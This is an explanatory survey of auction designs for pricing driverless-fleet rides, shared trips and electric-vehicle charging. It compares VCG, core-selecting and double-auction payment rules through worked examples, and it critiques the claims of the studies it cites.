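A core-selecting auction picks the winners as before, then chooses payments from the core calculated from the bids. *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods (2017)* points out that paying winners their own bids is one such rule. However, that rule leaves bidders guessing how to bid, which the VCG rule was meant to prevent. Day and Milgrom instead recommend the core payments that are best for the bidders.

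The most widely used rule does this in two steps. It finds the core payments with the best total for the bidders, which in a tender is the highest, and then chooses the ones among them nearest to the VCG payments. In the example, the highest core total is 11.5, which is 0.5 less than the VCG total, so the rule lowers each winner's payment by 0.25 and pays A 8.75 and C 2.75.

Checking every group would take too long in a large auction. Day and Raghavan, in *Computing Core Payments in Combinatorial Auctions*, describe a method that looks only for the group with the biggest complaint:

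1. Start from the VCG payments, 9 for A and 3 for C. Each then has a profit of 1.
2. Add each winner's profit to its bids and run winner determination again. A now asks 9 for two seats and C asks 3, a total of 12. B's 11.5 is cheaper, so B has a complaint.
3. Add the limit of 11.5 for A and C together and recalculate the payments, which gives 8.75 and 2.75.
4. Repeat. With profits of 0.75 added, A and C ask 11.5, no combination is cheaper, and the method stops.

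Day and Raghavan tested this on auctions with up to 128 items and 500 bids, and the British telecoms regulator adopted a version for its spectrum sales. Bünz, Seuken and Lubin say in *A Faster Core Constraint Generation Algorithm for Combinatorial Auctions* that it may still take days on hard cases, but a ride request is far too small for that to matter.

The savings are largest where the VCG rule overpays most. The five small operators that collected 30 in total under VCG could receive at most 10 in the core, which is their rival's bid, or 2 each if they split it equally.

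Core payments also remove the profit from false names. Day and Milgrom prove that, among auctions that always choose the efficient outcome, the core-selecting ones are exactly those in which a bidder can never earn more by bidding under several names than it would earn under VCG with one name. Under VCG, S, with two seats that cost it 5.5 each, could take a trip from G by posing as two operators and collect 18. In a core-selecting auction, the two names would together receive at most G's 10, and S would lose at least 1.

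### A version for driverless fleets

Yu and Lam (2019), in *Core-Selecting Auctions for Autonomous Vehicle Public Transportation System*, revisit Lam's earlier auction, replacing VCG payments with core payments in a reverse auction among fleet operators. According to the abstract, they made the change because the VCG version is vulnerable to "payoff reduction" and shill bidding. The abstract reports that in simulations the new rule lowered the service charge and suppressed untruthful bids, shill bids and coalitions, with computing time that grew in proportion to the size of the problem.

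These claims come from the abstract, which gives no figures, but some can be checked by reasoning. If the bids stay the same, the charge is lower whenever the VCG price lies outside the core, because every core price is then below it. Linear time is also plausible, because a five-seat request has few groups of winners to check and merging the operators' price lists takes time proportional to the number of lists.

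The claims about behaviour are harder to accept as stated. An operator acting alone has no reason to misreport under the VCG rule, so a core rule cannot make its bid more truthful. Any improvement has to come from discouraging false names and rings of losing bidders, such as X and Y when they underbid G together. Under a core rule, a ring of operators that would win anyway can still raise the price by keeping one of its members out. If every bidder offers a single seat, the VCG payments are already in the core, so a core rule that stays as close to them as possible gives the same payments.

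Yu and Lam also say their mechanism can maximise the customer's utility. Within the core, the customer does best by paying the winners what they bid, which is 10 in the example. Operators would then have the strongest reason to raise their bids.

### What padding a bid is worth

Suppose A asks 8.9 for two seats under the nearest-to-VCG rule, while everyone else is truthful. As before, this bid leaves A's VCG payment at 9 and cuts C's to 2.1. These payments total 11.1 and are in the core, so the rule does not change them. A receives 9 instead of 8.75 and gains 0.25. C loses 0.65, and the customer saves 0.4.

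A could not have gained more with any other bid. *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods*, following Day and Milgrom, shows that in tenders generally, the most a bidder can gain by misreporting is its VCG payment minus its core payment. The total incentive to misreport is therefore the amount by which the rule lowers the price below the VCG price.

| Payment rule | A receives | C receives | Customer pays | Most A can gain by misreporting | Most C can gain |
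|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 9 | 3 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearest to VCG in the core | 8.75 | 2.75 | 11.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Own bids | 8 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

This is why Day and Milgrom want the core payments that are best for the bidders, since any lower core payments would give bidders more reason to bid untruthfully. It also means that a core rule gives bidders the most reason to do so where it saves the customer the most. Each of the five small operators receives 2 instead of 6, so each could gain nearly 4 by asking 5.9 for its seat. The five still win if only one does this, but if two do, their total is 14.8 and the rival gets the trip. The customer then pays 14.8 for a service that costs the rival 10 to provide, when the five could have provided it for 5.

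Similarly, in the three-seat example, if C asks 2.9 and A asks 8.9, the split ride would cost 11.8, so the broker puts all three passengers in A's vehicle. C earns nothing, A earns 0.5, and the trip costs 11 instead of 10.

Well-informed operators could avoid such accidents. Day and Milgrom show that if everyone knows everyone's costs, the winners can each bid their cost plus their core profit and no more. A would ask 8.75 and C 2.75, which together match B's 11.5, so neither could ask for more without losing. With the tie going to A and C, any core-selecting rule would pay them exactly those amounts. But real operators do not know each other's costs, which is why one would run an auction.

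The price when A asks 8.9 also contradicts a theorem by Day and Milgrom, which states that a seller's lowest core revenue never falls when bids rise. For a tender, this would mean that the highest core price never rises when an operator asks for less. Yet the customer pays 11.1 when A asks 8.9 and 11.5 when A asks 8. They argue in the proof that better bids only tighten the core conditions, but those conditions also depend on the best total with everyone present, and improving that total loosens them.

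Day and Milgrom conclude that their preferred rules give an auctioneer no reason to exclude qualified bidders, but this can also fail. Suppose a customer wants three seats. East and West each have one free seat in a passing car, at a cost of 2, and an empty car further away that would take two passengers for 8 or three for 9. One of them wins with its empty car and receives 9. If a newcomer then offers one seat at 2, three passing cars can do the job for 6. The highest core payments are 5 each for East and West and 2 for the newcomer. The price rises from 9 to 12, so the customer would be better off without the newcomer.

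### How much bidders would pad

Defenders of core rules reply that a profitable lie is hard to find and that most bidders will not look for one. Day and Milgrom compare auctions with the old procedure for matching American doctors to hospitals, which was open to manipulation in theory, though in practice hardly any doctor could have gained from manipulating it. They also think economists give truthfulness too much priority over other things an auctioneer cares about, such as being able to explain the result to the public.

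Erdil and Klemperer, in *A New Payment Rule for Core Selecting Package Auctions*, argue instead that small, almost riskless lies are often easy to find. In the example, A can gain without aiming for 8.9. Up to a bid of 8.5, every 0.1 that A adds to its bid for two seats raises its payment by 0.05, because the higher bid lowers C's VCG payment and so reduces the excess that A and C must give up.

Erdil and Klemperer propose measuring distance from a reference point that does not depend on the bids. Suppose the broker fixes reference payments of 8.6 for A and 2.6 for C in advance, perhaps from a tariff per kilometre. The nearest payments that add up to 11.5 are again 8.75 and 2.75, but A no longer gains by asking 8.1 or 8.2. It can still get 9 by asking 8.5 or a little more, because that bid lowers the limit on C's payment. Erdil and Klemperer claim only that such rules do better against small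 deviations from truthful bids and no worse against large ones.

Several studies have calculated what bidders would do if each knew their own values but only the likely range of the others'. The standard test case is a sale of two items with three bidders. Two small bidders want one item each and value it between 0 and 1, and a large bidder wants both and values the pair between 0 and 2. Goeree and Lien found that in a simple environment, core pricing gave lower average revenue than the VCG rule, less efficient outcomes, and results further from the true core. When bidders bid below their values, payments that are in the core based on the bids may not be in the core based on the true values.

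Bünz, Lubin and Seuken (2022) give figures for the test case in *Designing Core-Selecting Payment Rules*. Under the nearest-to-VCG rule, the small bidders bid about 0.17 below their values, which average 0.5, and the large bidder bids truthfully. The auction achieves 98 per cent of the possible welfare, and the seller collects 91 per cent of what the VCG rule would bring in. The rule is designed to raise low revenues, but here it reduces average revenue. If tenders for rides worked the same way, customers would pay more on average than under VCG, although they would avoid its worst cases.

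Results differ in other settings. In a larger auction with eight items and six bidders, the same rule brought in 108 per cent of VCG revenue when values were spread evenly and 137 per cent when the small bidders' values were mostly high. Bünz and colleagues also cite work by Ausubel and Baranov, who found that core rules do better, and VCG worse, when bidders' values are correlated. Fleets quoting for the same trip face the same distance and traffic, so their costs are probably somewhat correlated. In a laboratory experiment by Marszalec, which Bünz and colleagues describe, three core rules gave more efficient results than VCG, perhaps because participants tried to collude under VCG.

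Bidders' incentives also depend on which rule within the core is chosen. Lubin, Bünz and Seuken (2015), in *New Core-Selecting Payment Rules with Better Fairness and Incentive Properties*, compared 85 rules and found that the nearest-to-VCG rule gives bidders large incentives to misreport and favours bigger bidders. Their 2022 study compared 366 rules in 29 versions of the two-item sale. Compared with the nearest-to-VCG rule, the best all-round rule brought bids about 17 per cent closer to the truth and raised revenue by about 7 per cent and efficiency by 1 per cent. The best rules gave bidders with high values better incentives than the standard rule does, so the search for efficiency led away from the earlier concern with fairness to small bidders.

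### What the broker would have to know

None of these rules can be truthful. They all pick the cheapest outcome and pay losers nothing, and Holmström's theorem shows that the only truthful payments for such an auction are the VCG payments. Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm (2025), in *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions*, show that truthful auctions are no longer limited to VCG payments if the auctioneer knows something about the bidders beforehand.

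Suppose the broker can see where A's vehicle is and knows that carrying two passengers cannot cost A more than 8.5. It can then calculate A's payment using the total cost if A's cost were 8.5, instead of the total cost without A. That total is 10.5, so A receives 10.5 − 2 = 8.5, whatever it bids within the known range. C still receives 3. The customer pays 11.5, which is in the core, and nobody gains by lying.

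Prasad and colleagues prove that a truthful core-selecting auction exists only if payments calculated this way are in the core. When the broker has no useful information, these payments equal the VCG payments. The method also depends on the broker's information being accurate. If the trip actually costs A 8.7, A loses 0.2 by taking part, and a fleet that expects this will stop bidding.

Even VCG payments that are in the core can leave the customer with a small share of the gains. If a trip is worth 11 to a passenger, North's cost is 7 and South's is 10, the VCG price is 10. The passenger gains 1 and North gains 3, but any price from 7 to 10 is in the core. Maniyar shows that, for sales, the most equal core outcome gives everyone the same gain, except that no bidder gains more than its VCG profit. For this trip, North and the passenger would gain 2 each, at a price of 9, and South would gain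 nothing. No truthful auction could always reach such divisions, so Maniyar has the parties bargain instead. The bargaining rules lead to the equal division only if all the parties know what the trip is worth and what it costs.

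## What happens when many customers are served at once and bid too?

Lam's broker settles each request separately, assuming that one customer's trip does not affect the next. But customers compete for the same seats, and the cost of a trip depends on where the vehicle's previous trip ended.

Suppose the only vehicle near a station has two free seats, and any trip from there costs its operator 4. A student asks for one seat and would pay up to 6. A minute later a couple asks for two seats and would pay up to 14. A broker that takes requests in order sells a seat to the student, for a gain of 2, and then has to turn the couple away. A broker that waits for both requests serves the couple instead, for a gain of 10.

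The route matters in a similar way. Suppose a trip from the centre to the airport costs an operator 10, and the return trip costs 10 if a vehicle is already at the airport but 20 if one has to drive out empty. If the operator has to quote for the return before knowing whether it has won the outward trip, it can ask 20 and perhaps miss a passenger it could have carried for 10, or ask 10 and perhaps lose 10 on the trip.

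### Settling a batch

Yu and colleagues designed an auction that settles many requests together. It is a double auction, in which customers and operators both submit bids. The broker collects requests until a set time has passed or enough have arrived, and collects the next batch while it settles the current one. Each customer states the number of seats, the type of service and the most they would pay. Each operator then prices the seats in each of its vehicles for each request.

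Let cᵣ be the most that customer r would pay, and let yᵣ be 1 if the broker serves request r and 0 if it does not. Let bₖ(m, r) be the price that vehicle k asks for carrying m passengers of request r, and let xₖ(m, r) be 1 if the broker accepts that bid. The broker chooses the x's and y's to

maximise Σᵣ cᵣ yᵣ − Σₖ Σᵣ Σₘ bₖ(m, r) xₖ(m, r)

subject to

- Σᵣ Σₘ m xₖ(m, r) ≤ fₖ for every vehicle k, where fₖ is its number of free seats
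- Σₖ Σₘ m xₖ(m, r) ≥ qᵣ yᵣ for every request r, where qᵣ is the number of seats it needs
- Σₖ Σₘ xₖ(m, r) ≤ 1 for every non-splittable or private request
- only bids for all the seats of an empty vehicle count for a private request
- every x and y is 0 or 1

The limit fₖ makes the requests depend on each other, because a seat given to one customer is no longer free for another. This limit also accounts for most of the computing time. The broker either serves a request completely or leaves it out, and it leaves out any request whose customer would pay less than the cheapest available bids.

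This objective corrects Lam's definition of social welfare, which left out the customer. It still uses the operators' bids as their costs, so it equals true welfare only if everyone reports honestly. The design also drops Lam's menu and has each customer choose a type of service before the bidding, which stops operators from steering customers between services.

Batching as designed here solves the competition for seats but not the airport problem, where routes are linked. The program treats a vehicle's cost for two requests as the sum of its two bids, so an operator cannot bid 10 for the outward trip, 20 for the return and 20 for both.

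### How much did batching gain?

Yu and colleagues ran 875 random cases, 25 for each combination of 5 to 100 requests with 10 to 1,000 vehicles. Each request needed one to eight seats. The most a customer would pay was the length of the trip times the number of passengers times a random factor, and operators' bids used the same formula, less 10 per cent. The paper gives the factor an average of 0, which would make half the prices negative, but an average of 1 fits the results. In these tests, therefore, an extra seat costs as much as the first, and a vehicle's position does not affect the bids.

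The largest cases, with 1,000 vehicles and 100 requests, took about 30 seconds on an ordinary computer, which is fast enough for a broker that collects requests over a few minutes.

The authors then handled the same requests one at a time, first with Lam's VCG auction and then with their own auction applied to batches of one. This is a selection of the results, as a share of the welfare that the full batch achieved:

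| Vehicles | Requests | Lam's VCG auction, one at a time | Batch auction, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 56.1% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 10 | 60.5% | 61.7% |
| 10 | 100 | 33.6% | 34.3% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 42.4% | 46.1% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 43.9% | 54.8% |

Over all the combinations, Lam's VCG auction reached 33.6 to 60.5 per cent of the batch welfare. Yu and colleagues' own auction, which does not use VCG payments, reached only 34.3 to 65.4 per cent when it handled one request at a time, so most of the gap has nothing to do with how the broker pays operators. Yu and colleagues attribute the smaller gap between the two one-at-a-time methods to VCG not guaranteeing customers the highest utility, but that concerns who gets the gain, and payments cancel out of total welfare. A likelier cause is that the two auctions serve different requests, since Lam's needs at least two bidders and ignores what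 the trip is worth to the customer.

Competition for seats can explain the result with 10 vehicles and 100 requests, where the vehicles have room for only a small fraction of the passengers and early arrivals fill them, but not the result with 1,000 vehicles and 5 requests, where the one-at-a-time auctions lost more than half the welfare. The first four customers need at most 32 seats, so at least 968 vehicles are still untouched when the broker reaches the fifth. Losing so few vehicles should barely reduce welfare. With five requests, the loss also grew as vehicles were added, whereas a shortage of seats would make it shrink. Something else in the test must have differed between the methods, and the paper does not identify it.

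A separate experiment suggests a smaller benefit. In a conference paper on auctions for travel platforms, Ding, Qi and Jian (2022) simulated 800 travellers booking trips on a small road network served by a ride-hailing company and an on-demand bus company. Serving them in order of arrival achieved about 80 per cent of the welfare possible if the platform had known every request in advance. The settings differ, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but a 20 per cent loss seems more believable than a 50 per cent loss for a system that is not badly overcrowded.

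### What the batch auction charges

Yu and colleagues' price rule starts from the limit on free seats. Suppose the broker dropped this limit for vehicle k and instead deducted a charge λₖ for each seat it used there. The broker would assign more seats than the vehicle has if the charge were too low, and leave seats unused if it were too high. The charge that comes closest to balancing the two is the vehicle's dual price, or shadow price.

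The rule multiplies the dual price by the number of seats sold to get the vehicle's total income, then divides this among its customers in proportion to the vehicle's bids. In the paper's example, a vehicle asks 4 to carry two passengers from one request and 5 to carry three from another, and its dual price is 2.5 a seat. Its income is 5 × 2.5 = 12.5 and its bids total 9, so each customer pays 12.5/9, or about 1.389, times the vehicle's bid for their request. The charges are 5.56 and 6.94.

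To see why this is not truthful, suppose the vehicle has five free seats, and the two parties would pay up to 12 and 20. The broker also turned away a couple who would have paid 9 for a trip the vehicle offered at 4. Serving the couple would have gained 5, or 2.5 per seat. Serving the party of two gains 12 − 4 = 8, or 4 per seat. Any dual price from 2.5 to 4 per seat balances supply and demand.

If the broker uses the lowest such price, the operator can raise it by cutting its bid for the couple it does not carry. If it bids 2 instead of 4, the couple's trip would gain 7, or 3.5 a seat. The broker still turns the couple away, but the dual price is now 3.5 and the vehicle's income rises from 12.5 to 17.5. If the broker uses the highest price instead, the party of two can lower it from 4 to 3 by claiming that their trip is worth 10 rather than 12, which cuts their fare from 8.89 to 6.67. A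 truthful rule needs prices that do not depend on a participant's own bid.

The rule has a worse problem when seats go unsold. Suppose a vehicle has five free seats and receives one request for two, where the customer would pay 9 and the operator asks 4. Another free seat would be worth nothing to anyone, so the dual price is zero and the vehicle's income is 2 × 0 = 0. The paper states that the income always covers the bids, but here it does not.

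The mistake is that the program has already subtracted the bid before the seat charge is applied. The dual price is what a seat is worth on top of the bid, so a consistent rule would charge the bid plus the dual price for each seat. The two customers in the paper's example would pay 4 + 5 = 9 and 5 + 7.5 = 12.5. A vehicle with empty seats would receive its own bid, which covers its costs but gives it an incentive to overstate them. The simulated charges averaged between about 1.7 and 2.6 a seat even when vehicles far outnumbered requests. The printed rule would have brought them close to zero, so the simulation probably used a different rule.

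### When the customer bids too

Even without batching, there is a reason to ask customers what a trip is worth to them. Suppose two operators could carry a customer, at costs of 4 and 9, and the customer values the trip at 7. If only the operators bid, the VCG price is 9, so the customer declines the trip, as North's passenger did, and a gain of 3 is lost.

A broker that knew the customer's value could use it as a price ceiling, but the customer has a reason to understate it. The obvious step is to treat the customer as another bidder and apply the VCG rule to everyone. Each participant then pays for the loss that its presence causes the others, or receives the gain that it brings them:

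- Without the customer, nobody travels and the operators have no costs. With the customer, the operators' costs are 4. The customer pays 4.
- Without the cheaper operator, the customer would not travel, because the other operator's cost of 9 is more than the trip is worth. With it, the customer gets a trip worth 7. The operator receives 7.

Both have good reason to bid honestly, and the trip goes ahead. But the broker collects 4 and pays out 7, a deficit of 3. Any price from 4 to 7 would have suited both parties, and the VCG rule gives each of them the price in that range that is best for it.

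Competition between operators shrinks the broker's deficit. If the second operator's cost were 4.50, the winner would receive 4.50 and the broker would lose only 0.50. The deficit also shrinks if another customer wants the same seat, because the winning customer then pays more. Suppose two customers value a trip at 7 and 5, and two operators with one seat each have costs of 4 and 6. The first customer travels with the first operator and pays 5, the operator receives 6, and the broker loses 1.

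The deficit shrinks relative to the gains from trade as the market grows. Suppose n customers and n operators each want to trade one seat, with values and costs equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. On average, there are n/2 worthwhile trips, and each operator receives 1/(2n + 1) more per trip than the customer pays. With one customer and one operator, the average deficit is 1/6. With 100 of each, it is about 0.25, spread over about 50 trips that each create a gain of about 0.5, so the loss per trip is about 1 per cent of the gain.

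### Why no procedure can avoid the conflict

A broker might hope to find some cleverer rule that loses nothing. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that none exists for a single buyer and a single seller. Each knows its own value, and each thinks of the other's as a random draw from a known range. If the two ranges overlap and any value within them is possible, no procedure has all of these properties:

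- Trade takes place exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does.
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part, whatever its own value.
- Nobody outside has to put money in.

The theorem covers haggling and posted prices as well as auctions, because for any equilibrium of any bargaining game there is a procedure in which the parties report their values and honest reports give the same result. Vickrey had already shown that no rule could be both efficient and free of subsidy if honesty had to be best whatever the others did. Myerson and Satterthwaite require only that honesty be best on average. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had found procedures that meet this weaker standard without a subsidy, but some participants would expect to lose and refuse to take part.

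The case with values and costs between 0 and 1 shows why. If the trip takes place exactly when it is worth making, a customer with value v travels with probability v. The customer's expected profit must then rise at rate v as v increases, or some customers would gain by claiming a slightly different value. A customer with value 0 expects no profit, so one with value v expects v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all customers. The same reasoning gives the operator an average of 1/6. But the trips create an average gain of only 1/6, so an outsider has to supply the other 1/6. This equals the average VCG deficit, so in this case no efficient procedure needs a smaller average subsidy than the VCG rule.

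Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trips will not happen. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the best procedure in this example lets a trip go ahead only when the customer's value exceeds the operator's cost by at least 1/4. Chatterjee and Samuelson had already studied a simple game with this result. Both sides name a price, and they trade at the average if the customer's is higher. In equilibrium, an operator with a cost of 0.40 asks about 0.52 and a customer with a value of 0.60 offers about 0.48, so they miss a deal worth 0.20. About 44 per cent of the worthwhile trips are lost in this way, but these are the least valuable, and 84 per cent of the total gain remains.

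The conflict disappears if the ranges do not overlap. If a customer would certainly pay 12 for a trip that never costs more than 9, a broker can offer a fixed price of 10. The conflict can also disappear when only a few values are possible. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 is always efficient.

Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, point to another assumption, that each unit of money is always worth the same to a person. They find that two parties can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough or if their wealth affects their choices enough. This seems less likely to help with taxi fares, which are small compared with most customers' incomes.

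For a broker, the theorem matters most in a quiet suburb where one customer faces one or two operators. Gresik and Satterthwaite explain that it matters less in a large market, because each trader has almost no effect on the price and therefore little reason to misreport. A busy city centre may come close to such a market, although operators that own hundreds of vehicles could still move the price.

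### Leaving out the least valuable trip

Suppose three customers value a seat at 12, 9 and 7, and three operators can each provide one at costs of 4, 5 and 6. All three trips are worth making. Under the VCG rule, each customer pays 6 and each operator receives 7, which leaves a total shortfall of 3. The simplest way to fix this is to give up one trip.

A broker can instead cancel the trip between the customer at 7 and the operator at 6, and use their bids as prices for the rest. Each remaining customer pays 7 and each remaining operator receives 6:

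| Rule | Trips | Customer pays | Operator receives | Broker's balance | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 3 | 6 | 7 | −3 | 13 |
| Cancel the least valuable trip | 2 | 7 | 6 | +2 | 12 |

Honest bidding remains best, because the bids that set the prices belong to people who do not trade. The rule always cancels the least valuable worthwhile trip, so little welfare is lost when many trips take place. If only one trip is worthwhile, however, the rule cancels it.

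Zhang, Wen and Zeng adapted this idea to shared rides, but later writers disagree about their mechanism's budget balance. Karamanis, Anastasiadis and colleagues (2019), in *Assignment and Pricing of Shared Rides in Ride-Sourcing using Combinatorial Double Auctions*, say that the broker never makes a loss. Schwarzstein and Schouery (2020), in *Budget-balanced and strategy-proof auctions for ridesharing*, say that budget balance is not guaranteed, and that each driver can take only one passenger at a time.

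*TRUST-SC* (2026) presents a truthful double auction for crowdsourced jobs that workers must travel to. It also describes the Multi-Item Double Auction, an existing truthful auction for several kinds of goods. Payments in that auction balance exactly, and its shortfall from the best possible gain shrinks as the market grows. However, the Multi-Item Double Auction requires the goods to be substitutes for every trader, and an operator whose first seat is expensive and whose other seats are cheap does not meet that condition.

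### Minimum fares for shared rides

Sharing a vehicle can create a deficit even when the broker knows the operator's cost. Suppose two passengers want to make the same journey, each values it at 10, and the car costs 6 to run whether it carries one or both. The VCG rule charges each passenger the extra cost of carrying that passenger. This is zero because the car would run for the other passenger anyway, so both travel free and the cost of 6 is not covered.

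Schwarzstein and Schouery fix this for a single driver who wants to share the cost of a trip. Each passenger has a minimum fare that does not depend on the bids, and the system considers only trips on which the minimum fares cover the driver's cost. If the minimum is 3 each, the two passengers pay 6 in total, which is exactly the driver's cost.

This repair fails if the second passenger values the trip at only 2. That passenger drops out, and the other one's minimum fare of 3 does not cover the car's cost of 6. Nobody travels, although the trip was worth 10. A minimum fare of 6 would save that trip, but two passengers would then pay 12 for a car that costs 6, and a passenger willing to pay only 5 could not join them even though filling an empty seat costs nothing.

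The study compared three truthful auctions with minimum fares. The first picks passengers as the VCG rule does and charges each the VCG price or the minimum fare, whichever is higher. The second applies the VCG rule to the amounts by which bids exceed the minimum fares. The third, the Weighted Minimum Surplus auction, is the study's main proposal. It multiplies the number of passengers on each trip by the smallest of these excess amounts and chooses the trip with the highest result.

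They tested these on simulated trips across about 100 square kilometres of São Paulo, with a car that took up to three passengers. This was the average welfare as a share of the VCG maximum, when the minimum fare was the cost of driving straight from a passenger's pickup to their dropoff:

| Passengers bidding | VCG with minimum fares | VCG on the excess | Weighted Minimum Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
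| 10 | 100% | 88% | 81% |
| 25 | 100% | 98% | 92% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

The loss of welfare looks negligible, but the test favored minimum fares. The simulated bids were never below the minimum, so the test excluded the passengers whom such fares would turn away. There was also little deficit for them to cover. With ten or more people competing for three seats, plain VCG made a loss only in some cases, and its average profit was at least half the total welfare.

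The Weighted Minimum Surplus auction offers a guarantee about profit that the VCG versions lack. Suppose three passengers each value a trip at 7, with a minimum fare of 1 and a cost of 0.50 per passenger. Both VCG versions charge them 1 each, while the Weighted Minimum Surplus auction charges 5. The higher fares may attract drivers, but they give passengers little reason to prefer this auction. It can also charge a lower bidder more than a higher one. In the paper's example, a passenger who bid 12 pays 10, while one who bid 14 and had the same minimum fare pays 6.67.

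All these auctions assume that the driver's cost is public, so only the passengers have private information. Myerson and Satterthwaite studied the case where both sides do. In Lam's model, the operators know their costs but the broker does not, so the repair would not work there without some way to check the costs they report.

### Platforms that own or coordinate the vehicles

The double auction of Karamanis and colleagues also has only one side with private information. The platform owns its fleet and knows what a vehicle costs per minute. Riders report how much they value their time, and the platform chooses pairs of riders to share a vehicle, accounting for each rider's wait and detour. A rider's value can therefore depend on who else is in the car, which neither Lam's auction nor the batch auction allows.

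Serving many customers at once and taking their bids makes the calculation harder. For 17 vehicles and 34 riders in Manhattan, an exact solver took 4,127 seconds. Simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck, took 4.5 seconds and came within 5.2 per cent of the best total. In 30 test cases it was never more than 5.4 per cent below the best total.

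VCG payments stop being truthful when the broker does not find the optimum, so the paper drops them and has riders pay according to their own bids. This gives riders a reason to bid less than the trip is worth to them. In the paper's example of three riders and one vehicle, the best pairing gains 8 and the best one without the second rider gains 3. The second rider, who values the trip at 8, could bid just over 3 and still travel.

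To limit the damage, the platform sets everything except the value of time. It charges a fixed rate per minute plus a flat fee equal to half the vehicle's cost for the longest wait and detour it allows. With the paper's vehicle cost of £12.96 an hour and limit of 25 minutes, the flat fee is £2.70 a rider. The fares of two riders then always cover the vehicle's cost, even if both claim that their time is worth nothing, so the platform never loses money. However, it no longer learns riders' true valuations.

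Ding and colleagues extend the same idea to Mobility-as-a-Service, in which one platform sells trips that combine buses, shared cars, taxis and other transport. They use VCG payments for travellers, and in a test with 50 travellers, the platform accepted 35. Their model avoids the deficit because each traveller adds a separate cost, so the VCG price always covers that cost, plus something extra if the traveller displaces another. Two passengers in one car can both ride free only when they share a cost.

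For travellers who arrive over time, one method replaces VCG with prices learned from earlier bids. The platform estimates the dual price of each stretch of the route and accepts anyone who bids more than the total. Travellers pay that total, which does not depend on their own bid, so they gain nothing by lying. The method reached about 90 per cent of the welfare possible with full knowledge of all requests, against 80 per cent for serving people in order of arrival.

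Xi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive-compatible mechanisms for online resource allocation in Mobility-as-a-Service systems*, let the price of capacity vary with how much is left. Travellers state a trip time, a price, and how much delay and inconvenience they will tolerate, and the platform offers a bundle that they can refuse. They prove that the mechanism is truthful, individually rational and budget balanced, and simulate it with travel data from Sydney for thousands of users. Here too only the travellers bid. The transport companies cooperate with a regulator under government contracts, so unlike Lam's operators, they do not compete on price.

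*Mechanism design for coordinating vehicle-based mobile sensing tasks within the ride-hailing platform* (Liu, Ge and colleagues, 2024) studies a related design in which the suppliers do bid. Idle ride-hailing drivers bid to visit places and collect data there, for example on pollution. A plain VCG auction could exceed the data buyer's budget, so the modified auction excludes matches that are not worth their cost and changes the payments, while remaining truthful. In tests with New York taxi data, total cost was lower than under VCG, and the saving grew with the size of the fleet. But a sensing task can wait or go undone, and a data buyer can decline an expensive task more easily than a broker can turn away a passenger.

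### Bidding again in the next round

In repeated auctions, unlike a single one, truthful bidding is best only for passengers who do not think about later rounds. Schwarzstein and Schouery point out that a passenger can bid low on purpose, lose in a crowded round and travel more cheaply in a quieter one. Operators could likewise hold back vehicles if they expect higher prices in a few minutes.

The objective of Yu and colleagues also leaves out the losses from waiting. They suggest barring vehicles that cannot arrive within a time limit, but this does not shorten the wait for the batch to close. *Timing, Entry, and Revenue in Clock-Based Platform Markets* (2026) includes these losses in a model used to compare a double auction with posted prices, applied either immediately or in batches. In the model, riders incur a loss for every minute they wait, drivers incur a loss for every minute they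 are idle, and drivers decide whether to work at all. A longer batch gives the broker more combinations to choose from but makes riders and drivers wait longer.

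## How does the same rule price electric charging?

Electric driverless vehicles compete for plugs at busy charging stations. A station may sell time slots at a port. It may also sell power, when the cars plugged in could draw more than its grid connection can deliver. In both cases the vehicles are usually the buyers, the reverse of Lam's auction, so the highest bids win and the VCG rule makes each winner pay for the loss its presence causes the others.

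Suppose a station has one port free for two hours, and three cars each need one hour. This is what each would pay:

| Car | First hour | Second hour |
|---|---|---|
| P | 12 | 4 |
| R | 9 | 7 |
| S | 3 | 3 |

The best plan gives P the first hour and R the second, for a total value of 19. Without P, R would take the first hour and S the second, for a total of 9 + 3 = 12. With P, the others get a total value of only 7, so P pays 5. Of that, 2 is for pushing R back an hour and 3 is for shutting S out. R pays 3, also for shutting S out. A car that only takes a slot can never make the others better off, so the station never has to pay a driver and avoids the deficits of the double auction.

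As in the US spectrum sale, winners may pay nothing. Two cars that would each pay 10 for one hour get their slots free if their only rival is a van that would pay 9 for both hours.

*Mechanism Design for Efficient Allocation of Electric Vehicles to Charging Stations* (Rigas, Gerding and colleagues, 2020) compared the VCG rule with a fixed price when a planner assigns cars to several stations. The VCG rule served only 1.5 per cent more cars on average. Its advantage was that drivers could not gain by lying, whereas under the fixed price a driver who lied could take the place of one who did not.

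A station can also run its auction in rounds, so drivers do not have to state all their values at the start. In *Bidding for Preferred Timing* (2019), drivers bid for start times, and those left out of the provisional schedule raise their bids or accept other times. In a worked example with ten cars and three charging points, nine cars got a slot and the station collected 64 dollars. Some drivers won without bidding their full value.

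### Five cars on one cable

The most detailed recent application of the VCG rule to a station's power limit is by El Amrani, Horel and colleagues (2025), in *Scheduling the Charge of Temporally Flexible Electric Vehicles*. Their station can delay a car's departure, charge it only partly, or draw power out of its battery. Each driver's cost has three parts:

- a coefficient times the square of the gap, in hours, between the departure time the driver wanted and the one the station assigns
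- another coefficient times the square of the missing charge, in kilowatt-hours
- battery wear, in proportion to the energy that flows in or out

Because the delay is squared, a two-hour delay costs four times as much as a one-hour delay. Drivers report their preferred departure time, the charge they want and both coefficients. The station then picks the schedule with the lowest total of drivers' costs and the cost of electricity.

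Under the VCG rule, a driver pays the market price for the electricity that goes into the car, plus whatever the car's presence adds to the other drivers' costs and electricity bills. If its presence lowers them, the station subtracts the difference and may end up paying the driver. El Amrani and colleagues prove that an honest driver never does worse than by leaving with the battery as it was. That guarantee is weak, so they also compared the VCG schedule with plugging everyone in at once at market prices. In their simulations, drivers saved money under the VCG schedule, and saved more as the station got more crowded.

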